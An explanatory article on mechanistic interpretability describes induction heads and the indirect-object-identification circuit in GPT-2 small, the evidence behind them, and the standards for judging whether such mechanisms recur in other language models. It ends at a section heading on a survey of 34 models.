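# Induction heads and the indirect-object-identification circuit: which mechanisms recur across language models

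## What are induction heads and the indirect-object-identification circuit?

Induction heads and the indirect-object-identification (IOI) circuit are two mechanisms that researchers have found in transformer language models, the type of neural network behind GPT and most other text generators. An induction head helps the model continue repeated text. If "cat sat" appeared earlier in a text and "cat" appears again, the head raises the probability of "sat". The IOI circuit is a set of 26 components in one model, GPT-2 small, that together complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

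Both discoveries come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, described induction heads in very small models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that was not built for study. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, tiny by present standards, and anyone can download it and inspect all its weights.

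Researchers have reported induction heads in models of many sizes and families, but outside GPT-2 small they have found only parts of the IOI circuit. Induction heads are also among the IOI circuit's 26 components. To judge whether another model has "the same" mechanism, we need to know exactly what researchers originally found and how good their evidence was.

### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). At each position, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

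The model keeps one vector per token position between input and output. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The stream only carries information, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head typically works with 64 or 128 of them, so heads can pass information to one another in separate subspaces without interference.

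MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) and attention heads do the adding. An MLP transforms the vector at one position without using information from any other position. Only attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one. In the Mary and John sentence, the answer appears a dozen words before the point of prediction, so some attention head has to carry it forward.

A head's computation splits into where it attends and what it writes. Call the residual stream vectors x. For the current position i, the head gives every position j up to i an attention weight (leaving out scaling and normalisation):

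Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢ · QK · xⱼ)

The matrix QK is the product of two learned matrices. One turns xᵢ into a "query", the other turns each xⱼ into a "key", and the weight is large where query and key agree. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ

OV is also a product of two learned matrices, "output" and "value", and it determines what the head passes on from a position it attends to. The two halves can be separated in practice as well as in theory. Elhage and colleagues point out that recording all the attention weights on one run and holding them fixed on a second makes the logits of a model without MLPs a linear function of the input tokens.

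An earlier attention head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Changes to the queries or keys affect where the later head attends, while changes to the values affect what information it moves. The IOI circuit uses all three routes, and the induction mechanism depends on the keys.

### How an induction head completes a repeated phrase

A model with one attention layer can copy words from earlier in a text, but only crudely. The attention weight from "cat" to an earlier "sat" can depend on those two tokens and their positions, but not on the word before "sat", because no component has yet moved that information to the position of "sat". Adding a second layer removes this limitation, because the first layer can move the information before the second computes its attention weights.

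*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which an induction head continues with "sat". Two heads are involved, and the first is a previous token head. Its QK matrix favours the position immediately before the current one, whatever token is there. At "sat", the head attends to "cat", and its OV matrix writes the identity of "cat" into the residual stream at "sat", in a different subspace from the one that holds "sat". That position now encodes both the current token, "sat", and the previous one, "cat". The same thing happens throughout the text, so the position of "on" also encodes that the previous token was "sat".

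The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "cat", its query comes from the current token and its keys come from the marks. The query matches the key at "sat", which is marked as preceded by "cat", so the head attends there. Its OV matrix copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "sat". If the text continues with "sat", the same process raises the logit of "on" at the next step, so the head can reproduce a whole passage. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

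The weights implement a match between a token and a mark rather than storing a table of word pairs, so the mechanism works for any [A] and [B] in a sequence of the form [A][B]…[A]. Elhage and colleagues tested this on what they considered the hardest case, a string of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads still attended to the right places.

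Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how closely trained heads follow this description in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In two-layer models, he replaced each head's attention weights with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. For the previous token head, exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attention to exact [A][B]…[A] matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10%, leaving roughly a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained even in these small models.

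Induction heads could also work without previous-token information in their keys. In models that store position information in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, an earlier head could supply the position where the current token last occurred, and the induction head's query could then match the next position. Wang and colleagues found no significant influence on the queries of GPT-2 small's induction heads during the IOI task, but they did find previous token heads acting on the keys. At least on that task, the induction heads rely on previous token heads rather than this alternative.

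### The prefix-matching and copy scores

It is hard to read the mechanism off the weights of models with many layers and MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must increase the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

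The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated four times. It is the average attention that the head pays from each token to the tokens that followed that token in earlier repeats. The copy score uses 25 random tokens without repetition. The head's output is converted directly into logits, and only the increases above the average are kept. The score is the attended token's share of the total increase, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Both scores are averaged over ten sequences. The prefix-matching score depends on the head's QK matrix and the copy score on its OV matrix, and in small attention-only models both correlate well with measures computed from the weights.

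Wang and colleagues also use a "copy score", but they define it differently. They take the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiply it by the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and calculate how often the name is among the five highest logits. Because this score is a percentage and covers only names, it is not comparable with the other paper's copy score.

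Neither of the Olsson scores has a natural cut-off. Heads fall on a continuum, though a distinct group scores far above chance. A high score also shows only what a head does on random repeated text, and the IOI circuit shows that the same head can behave very differently on other text.

### Measuring the IOI task

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Each name, place and object is a single token, and the two names can appear in either order. Every sentence can be completed correctly by finding the two names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

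The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" at the final "to". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1, and it preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are neither name. The circuit is therefore an account of how the model chooses between the names, not of why it predicts a name at all.

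To find out which components matter, Wang and colleagues removed them, a procedure known as ablation. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over other prompts. Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain information about the repetition. They therefore averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the repetition.

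Ablation shows that a head matters, without showing which later components it acts on. For that they developed path patching, which tests one route from a sending head to a receiver (another head's query, key or value, or the final logits). It needs the original sentence and an alternative with three unrelated names, for example "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to":

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
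2. Run the original sentence again. Hold every head at its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the alternative sentence. Let the MLPs recompute, and record what the receiver would now take in.
3. Run the original sentence a last time with the recorded input at the receiver, let everything downstream recompute, and measure the logit difference.

All other heads stay frozen in the second step, so the change cannot reach the receiver through them. A fall in the logit difference therefore measures the effect of the direct route from sender to receiver, though that route may pass through MLPs. Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

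### Walking back through the circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the output and found that only a few of the heads acting at the final "to" had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 made the logit difference drop sharply. On average these heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in that name's direction. All have copy scores above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. The researchers named them name mover heads.

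Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead increased the logit difference. These negative name mover heads also attend to the name, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later explained what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components promote "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. An ablation that preserved only this behaviour kept 76.9% of the head's effect. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" in the IOI task through the same copy suppression.

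Name movers copy whatever name they attend to, but this doesn't explain why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching into their queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. At the final "to", these heads put about half of their attention on the second "John" (0.51 on average). Replacing their contribution to the name movers' queries shifts the name movers' attention towards the first "John". The task depends heavily on the S-inhibition heads, and removing all four reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0.24.

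What the S-inhibition heads write turned out to consist of two signals. The token signal carries the identity of the repeated name and amounts to "avoid John". The position signal carries the place of the first "John" and amounts to "avoid the second name in the list", whichever name that is. In normal sentences both point to the same word. To separate them, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' output from altered sentences and inserted it into the original run. From "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for instance, comes a correct token signal (John) with an inverted position signal, since the repeated name now stands first. Replacing all the names with random ones gives a token signal that is irrelevant to the original sentence. The logit differences were as follows:

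| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative value means that the model prefers "John". When the position signal is inverted, the model prefers "John" even if the token signal is original. The effects of the two signals are close to additive. If each signal counts as +1 when original and −1 when inverted, and a random token signal counts as 0, then 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token approximates the whole table with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the token signal. It appears to encode relative position, the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because adding a longer preamble to the sentence left the logit difference nearly unchanged (3.56 before, 3.57 after).

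The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so some earlier head must supply its position. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads that act at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate token heads. They attend to the first "John", and on random text they also attend strongly to earlier copies of the current token. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John".

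That is the attention pattern of an induction head, and the two heads also pass the standard test. On repeated random tokens, both rank among the model's five strongest heads for prefix matching and among the twenty that contribute most to the correct next token. At the second "John", they would normally promote "went" as the next word, but the IOI circuit does not rely on that copying. Instead, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as an indication of where the first "John" was. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with output from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. The position signal therefore comes from these heads,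 while the token signal must come from elsewhere, presumably the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads attend.

Wang and colleagues did not investigate how an induction head's output encodes a position. For lack of time, they also did not check the weights of the duplicate token heads or fully analyze the induction heads' parameters. The evidence for this part of the circuit comes only from attention patterns and patching results. If the model picks out "John" by detecting repetition, then repeating "Mary" as well should interfere with this. As predicted, the logit difference fell substantially in such prompts.

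The last step traces the circuit back from the induction heads. Path patching into their keys at "went", the word after the first "John", identified heads 2.2 and 4.11. On random text, these two heads attend to the preceding token more consistently than any others in the model. They are the previous token heads, and they mark "went" as preceded by "John".

The full list of heads includes a few weaker ones that the team found through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Head 0.10 shows a blurred duplicate token pattern, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 show a blurred induction pattern.

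| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after first "John" | First "John" | Marks the word as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Position of the repeated name |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Word after first "John" | Position of the repeated name |
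| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Names, varying by head | Partly replaces missing name movers |

Duplicate token heads and induction heads provide much the same information, but the circuit relies on both. When everything outside the circuit is ablated, the intact circuit has a logit difference of about 3.1. This falls to 0.60 without the duplicate token heads, to 0.97 without the induction heads, and to 1.31 without the previous token heads, on which the induction heads depend.

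### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the largest class in the table by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they ablated the three they had found all at once. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer and the model should have failed without them.

When the team repeated the path patching after the ablation, they found that other heads had compensated. Eight heads that did not already belong to another class had an effect above 2%, a threshold the team calls arbitrary, and they named these backup name mover heads. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second "John". Each head matters little individually, and swapping some for others would hardly change the circuit's behaviour. This class has the loosest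 definition of all, which makes it harder to look for in a second model.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. Later work casts doubt on dropout as the full explanation. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed after the name movers were removed, and attributed 39% of the total compensation to the two negative name movers. These heads suppress a name that earlier components already predict, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are gone. One of them, head 10.7, even contributes positively after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so this share of the compensation does not seem to require dropout.

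The backup heads proper work differently. In the intact model, the name movers' output causes them to attend less to the name that the name movers copy. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads' attention to that name recovers and they copy it. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that reduces this attention, but for most backup heads it was not the component of the name movers' output that directly encodes the predicted name.

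The term "backup" suggests a component that lies idle until another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from October 2026, dispute this. They vary the strength of the upstream signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through absence (λ = 0) to full inversion (λ = −1), and measure a downstream component's contribution at each step. A component that switches on in an emergency would stay flat and then jump. What they mostly find is a straight line:

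contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the upstream signal, and γ is a fixed slope. A negative γ means that the component always counteracts the upstream signal, even in the undamaged model, and ablation only removes that opposition. Most of the evidence comes from a true-or-false task in four larger models, where 68 of 81 downstream components had a reliable slope. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fit the line, all with negative slopes. This agrees well with the earlier finding that backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers copy it. The other three heads did not fit, so the account covers most of the compensation in this circuit but probably not all of it.

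Whichever explanation is right, a head can look unimportant when ablated even if it is normally responsible for most of the behavior, so a search that relies on single ablations may miss it.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Calling a set of components a circuit means claiming that they can perform the task without the rest of the model. Researchers test this claim, called faithfulness, by ablating every head outside the circuit and comparing the remaining logit difference with the full model's. For the 26-head circuit, the two differed by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

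*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the figure is highly sensitive to the method of ablation. The proposed circuit consists of particular connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads at particular positions. This leaves all the connections among the remaining heads in place, including those that are not part of the proposed circuit.

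Wang and colleagues also built a "naive" circuit of 13 heads by leaving out the backup and negative name movers and the three blurred heads. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, smaller than the complete circuit's. This is probably partly because the negative name movers lower the logit difference; removing them from the complete circuit raises it to 4.07. But the negative heads are active in the model on every one of these sentences, so a circuit can score better on faithfulness by omitting components that the model uses.

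For this reason they added two further criteria. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference in at least some situation. All 26 heads passed, though the difference for some was as little as 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness, the harder criterion, requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly whenever the same set of heads is removed from both. Suppose a model has two independent mechanisms for the same task, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, and the omission would show only when that mechanism was damaged, because the circuit would then fail while the model could still do the task.

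There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all, so the team first tried random sets and whole classes, which produced only small discrepancies. The team then ran a search that added heads one at a time, each time choosing from a random handful the head that most widened the gap between circuit and model. It found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence.) One set from the search combined name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with induction heads 5.5 and 5.8 and previous token head 2.2. Such sets mix heads from different classes and have no obvious interpretation, so they show that something is missing but not what it is. The full circuit did about as badly on this test as the naive one.

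Wang and colleagues present their account as incomplete, saying that the circuit performs most of the task. The circuit contains only attention heads, even though ablating the first MLP layer, or all the later MLP layers together, reverses the model's preference between the names. Wang and colleagues did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found heads that did not fit the name mover description. Anyone looking for the IOI circuit in a second model therefore starts from a partial description of the first. A head that appears in the second model but not in the list of 26 could be a real difference between the models or something the list left out.

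## What counts as finding the same mechanism in another model?

We cannot determine whether two models share a mechanism by comparing head numbers. Every head in a layer reads the same residual stream, and the model adds up their outputs, so swapping heads 6 and 9 of a layer, along with their weights, would not change any prediction. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's position in its layer is arbitrary even when two models have the same architecture and training data.

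Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the IOI circuit in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia-160M has twelve layers of twelve heads, like GPT-2 small. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the name mover heads they found there as 8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7. In GPT-2 small, the name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, while 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the correct name's score. Both models have heads that find the correct name and copy it, even though no name mover has the same number in both models and 10.7 has opposite roles in the two.

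### Five axes of correspondence

Strictly speaking, a finding about a mechanism concerns one trained model. Trott calls this a model instance, defined by its architecture, initial parameters and training dataset. GPT-2 small retrained from another random seed would be a second instance, and Wang and colleagues have no direct evidence about it. Neurophysiologists face a similar problem when they match cell types between brains, which they do by function, gene expression, timing and wiring. Trott follows their example and proposes five axes along which two mechanisms may correspond.

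Two components correspond functionally if they meet the same functional definition, wherever they are in their models. For example, tests by Tigges and colleagues show that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have heads that attend to the correct name and copy it.

The positional axis concerns a mechanism's depth in the model, and Trott separates absolute from relative position. The absolute claim "name movers sit in layer 9 or later" holds for GPT-2 small but fails for Pythia-160M, which has two name movers in layer 8. The relative claim "name movers sit in the last third of the layers" holds for both. Whether two models match in position can therefore depend on whether the claim is absolute or relative, especially when the models have different numbers of layers.

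Developmental claims are about when a mechanism forms in training. According to Tigges and colleagues, name movers emerge in the Pythia models after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training text. Checking this for another model requires snapshots saved during training, which most developers do not release. A mechanism can also form at about the same time in two models but in different layers. Trott found this for heads that attend to the preceding token in small Pythia models trained with different random seeds.

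The relational axis covers how a component interacts with others. For example, the claim that name movers take their queries from S-inhibition heads is true of both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. A stricter relational claim is that induction heads sit in the layer directly after a previous token head. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, this is true of heads 5.5, 5.8 and 5.9, which follow previous token head 4.11, but false of head 6.9.

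Configurational claims are about geometry, for example that heads with a certain function occupy a certain region of weight space. Comparing raw weights number by number would not work, because each model develops its own coordinates for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in small models by examining the eigenvalues of a head's weights, which do not depend on the coordinates. When a head copies a token, it raises that token's logit, and most of the eigenvalues are positive. A researcher could therefore test the configurational claim that the induction heads of both models have mostly positive eigenvalues.

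Trott considers function the minimal standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one, for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence, and disagreement is informative if researchers can trace it to a known difference between the models.

The functional standard is easy to apply too loosely, because attention patterns are much easier to measure than effects. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, picked out the five heads in Pythia 1B that attend most selectively to the correct name, then replaced their outputs with averages. Although these heads look like name movers, the share of prompts on which the correct name was the top prediction rose by 7 percentage points. They could still be name movers, because backup heads may have compensated for their loss. Backup heads do this in GPT-2 small, where the same test would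 have shown only a small drop from ablating the original name movers.

### The same steps in the same order

Tigges and colleagues asked whether a circuit's algorithm stays the same when the heads change. Under their standard of algorithmic consistency, two circuits match if they carry out the same steps in the same order, whichever heads perform them. They distinguish three steps for the IOI task: signalling the repeated name, steering the name movers away from it, and writing the output. Name movers and copy suppression heads both contribute to the last step.

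A model can meet this standard by keeping the same algorithm even when the heads that implement it change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the measured links between the algorithm's three steps did not shift dramatically.

The difficulty is deciding how finely to describe the steps. If the description is only "discard the repeated name and output the other", almost any model that solves the task would seem to use the same algorithm. A finer description shows differences. For example, Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate token heads found in the larger Pythia models' circuits. Copy suppression heads also have different effects, since they hurt performance in GPT-2 small by lowering the correct name's logit but help in Pythia by lowering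 the wrong name's.

Tigges and colleagues treat the missing duplicate token heads as a small difference within a broadly similar picture. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, read the same work as showing that Pythia uses a different circuit from GPT-2, though a consistent one across sizes. They argue that "the same algorithm" has no useful meaning until someone fixes the level of description, and they propose a test that does not require anyone to write the algorithm down:

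1. Alter components of model A that lie outside its circuit. The result is a variant of A that should still use the same algorithm.
2. Compare the internal representations of A with those of its variant and with those of model B, and record which is closer. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation turns one set of representations into the other.
3. Do the same starting from B, and repeat with new variants.

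The score is 0 if a model's own variant is always closer to it than the other model is. The score is 1 if each is closer half the time, which means the two models can't be distinguished by their representations. Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 small transformers built to detect whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, using six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries. Scores were high for models that shared an algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the test also measures partial similarity.

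On the IOI task, the average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13. This partly supports the view that the two families use different circuits. However, all Pythia models share their training data and basic design, which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated to the task. The test also relies on earlier circuit analyses to identify the components outside the circuit, which it then alters.

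### How much of the behaviour the parts account for

A second model might contain every step of the circuit and still get most of its answer by another route. The remedy is to measure causal share, the proportion of the behaviour that the named parts account for. Tigges and colleagues compute it for each step with path patching:

share = effect of ablating the named heads ÷ effect of ablating everything that could act at that step

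For example, the denominator for the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers is the effect of ablating all heads upstream of the name movers. In Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy suppression heads. These figures are not comparable with the GPT-2 small circuit's faithfulness score, which covers the whole circuit.

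Researchers decide by convention how large a share of an effect a mechanism must carry, and some set no minimum. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn invented labels for sentences from examples in the prompt. Gao and Gao count a link as replicated if the same intervention has an effect of the same sign, with an interval that excludes zero, while a matched control stays within noise. The effect sizes need not agree, and they differ by up to a factor of three. In one experiment, they changed the class of an example sentence and measured how much of the resulting effect passed through twenty "reader" heads, which fetch the matching label. These heads carried about 60% of the effect in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3-3B and roughly half in Llama-3.2-3B. All three results count as replications under this rule, but only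 SmolLM3-3B would pass if the rule required a share of 70%.

Measuring each head's contribution separately can also miss a mechanism that is spread across many heads. Gao and Gao describe "brake" heads, which lower the score of the most recent label, much as negative name movers lower the score of a name. They removed 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B one at a time, and none changed the model's preference for the correct label by more than 0.12 nats (a unit of log-probability). Removing the 24 strongest candidates together raised that preference by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

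### How much each standard demands

From the least demanding to the most, the standards run roughly as follows:

| Standard | What the second model must have |
|---|---|
| Attention pattern | A head that attends where the original head attends |
| Functional | A head that also has the expected effect on the output or on later heads |
| Relational | That head connected to the right kind of other heads |
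| Algorithmic consistency | Every step of the circuit, connected in the same order |
| Causal share | Those steps accounting for most of the behaviour |
| Configurational, in full | Matching weights, after allowing for different coordinates |

Position and timing do not fit into this order, because a head can form at the expected depth and point in training and still contribute nothing to the task. A requirement on either can be added to any row of the table, and how strict it is depends on whether the claim is about an exact layer or only a region.

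A standard can also seem demanding but be easy to meet because the architecture leaves no alternative. Gao and Gao therefore stated which parts of their circuit any transformer that does the task should have. For instance, attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when it has no information to retrieve. They would consider their account falsified if a fourth model lacked such a part. They expect training to determine which heads perform the task, how many there are and which layers they are in. Similarly, the standard induction mechanism needs two attention layers, so finding that an earlier head supports the induction head in every model reveals little about what the models learned.

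### Two very different definitions

Researchers have applied different standards from that table to the two mechanisms. Elhage and colleagues first used the term "induction heads" for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Olsson and colleagues called that usage "a bit vague" and instead defined induction heads by the test on repeated random tokens. They then tried to show separately that the heads that pass the test match the mechanism known from small models.

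Their definition therefore concerns one head's behaviour on one artificial input. A head can qualify even if it achieves prefix matching without a previous token head, and even if it doesn't matter for any natural task. Anyone with access to a model's internals can run the same test, whatever the model's size or vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues defined the IOI circuit as they investigated it, starting from one model's logits on sentences from 15 templates and naming each class of heads as they reached it. Most classes depend on one another. An S-inhibition head, for example, changes where the name movers attend, so researchers must find a second model's name movers before they can identify its S-inhibition heads. If that model writes the name in some other way, they have no starting point for the search. Name movers are the easiest class to test for individually, but Tigges and colleagues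 note that even their behaviour is specific to tasks like IOI, and that nobody had characterised what these heads do across ordinary text.

The full indirect-object-identification circuit is less likely to recur than a single mechanism because all seven of its classes of attention heads must appear. If each class had a 90% chance of appearing in another model, independently of the others, all seven would appear together in only 48% of models (0.9⁷). The chances are surely not independent, but requiring all seven classes is still stricter than requiring one.

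Part of the contrast between widespread induction heads and a partly replicated IOI circuit comes from how each is defined. If the IOI circuit were defined about as loosely as an induction head, as "some late head attends to the correct name and copies it", many more models would have it. If an induction head had to work through a previous token head and account for most of a model's ability to continue repeated text, fewer models would have a confirmed case. But we learn less about a model from knowing that it satisfies a loose definition. For example, nobody could have predicted the induction heads' role in the IOI circuit from the induction test.

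Tracing a circuit may not give a unique answer even within one model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour without error, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in real language models, too, more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for a behaviour, and that alternatives are more common when the model's answer is uncertain. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of one circuit. A difference between the circuits of two models therefore means little until we know how much two equally good circuits from the same model can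 differ.

### From a sample of models to a population

Most researchers who study a circuit in GPT-2 small hope to learn something about language models in general. In Trott's terms, the models they examine are a sample and the models they want to describe are a population. Generalizing from the sample works best if it represents the population, but Trott argues that researchers cannot yet say what a representative sample of language models would be. Companies and research groups build models for their own purposes, so even the full set of available models would not be a random sample of possible ones.

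Small samples would be a problem even with random selection. If 63% of models lacked a mechanism, three randomly chosen models would still all have it about 5% of the time (0.37³), so finding it in all three can't rule out at the usual 95% level that most models lack it. Adding models helps only to the extent that they differ in relevant ways. Tigges and colleagues examined many training snapshots and several sizes, but they acknowledge that all of these came from one family, with a shared architecture and training setup. Their sample provides evidence about the effects of training time and size, but hardly any about other data or designs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, suggests that the same ability can rest on different mechanisms even in models with the same architecture and training data.

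Wang and colleagues defend studying a single model by comparing it to a model organism in biology, where detailed work on one species leads to discoveries that matter for others. Research on GPT-2 small did show researchers what to look for elsewhere: heads can compensate for missing ones, and a head can pass on a word's location instead of the word itself. But researchers can't learn from one model how common these behaviors are. Biologists can also rely on common descent when they extend a finding from flies to mice, whereas separately trained models share only what their designers and training data have in common.

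### When a causal finding may be carried over

Even a finding that holds across a large sample of models may not hold for a particular model outside it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that findings in GPT-4 do not automatically hold in LLaMA or Claude, because models with different architectures and training can work differently. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observe that scientists often list reasons a finding might not transfer but rarely state the assumptions that would justify transferring it. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population using experiments on the original population and only observations of the new one.

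Their example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles and intended for New York, where people are older on average. Suppose it helps 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If a fifth of the people in Los Angeles are older, it helps 14% overall. If half the people in New York are older, it should help 20% there. The calculation is valid only if the treatment works the same way within each age group in both cities.

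Suppose the researchers recorded language skills, which correlate with age, instead of age itself. If language skills differ between the cities because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting, but it doesn't if New Yorkers just acquire the skills at a younger age. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so statistics alone cannot show which calculation is right. The researchers have to know which mechanism differs. Pearl and Bareinboim mark each mechanism that might differ between the populations and assume the rest are the same. If all of them might differ, nothing carries over from the old experiments.

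Attention patterns in a language model are observational evidence, which researchers can test experimentally with ablations. Someone who finds name-mover attention patterns in a new model and concludes that these heads produce the answer is assuming that pattern and effect are linked as they are in GPT-2 small. Xu's result for Pythia 1B is a reason not to take that for granted. Researchers can check by running the ablation on open models, but this can require too much computation. Tigges and colleagues tested the behaviour of the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter Pythia models but did not search them for circuits, to save computation. Any claim that those two models use the IOI circuit is therefore an inference from the smaller ones.

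Known differences between models also suggest which links to test first. GPT-2 adds information about each token's position to the residual stream, whereas Pythia models apply it inside the attention computation, so the position signal is an obvious place to look for a difference between the two families. Tigges and colleagues removed positional information from the S-inhibition heads' output in Pythia and kept the token information. The logit difference fell there too, and the name movers attended less to the correct name.

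## How widely have induction heads been found, and when do they form?

Olsson and colleagues were the first to run the repeated-token test for induction heads on a large scale, following 34 transformers through training.

### The survey of 34 models

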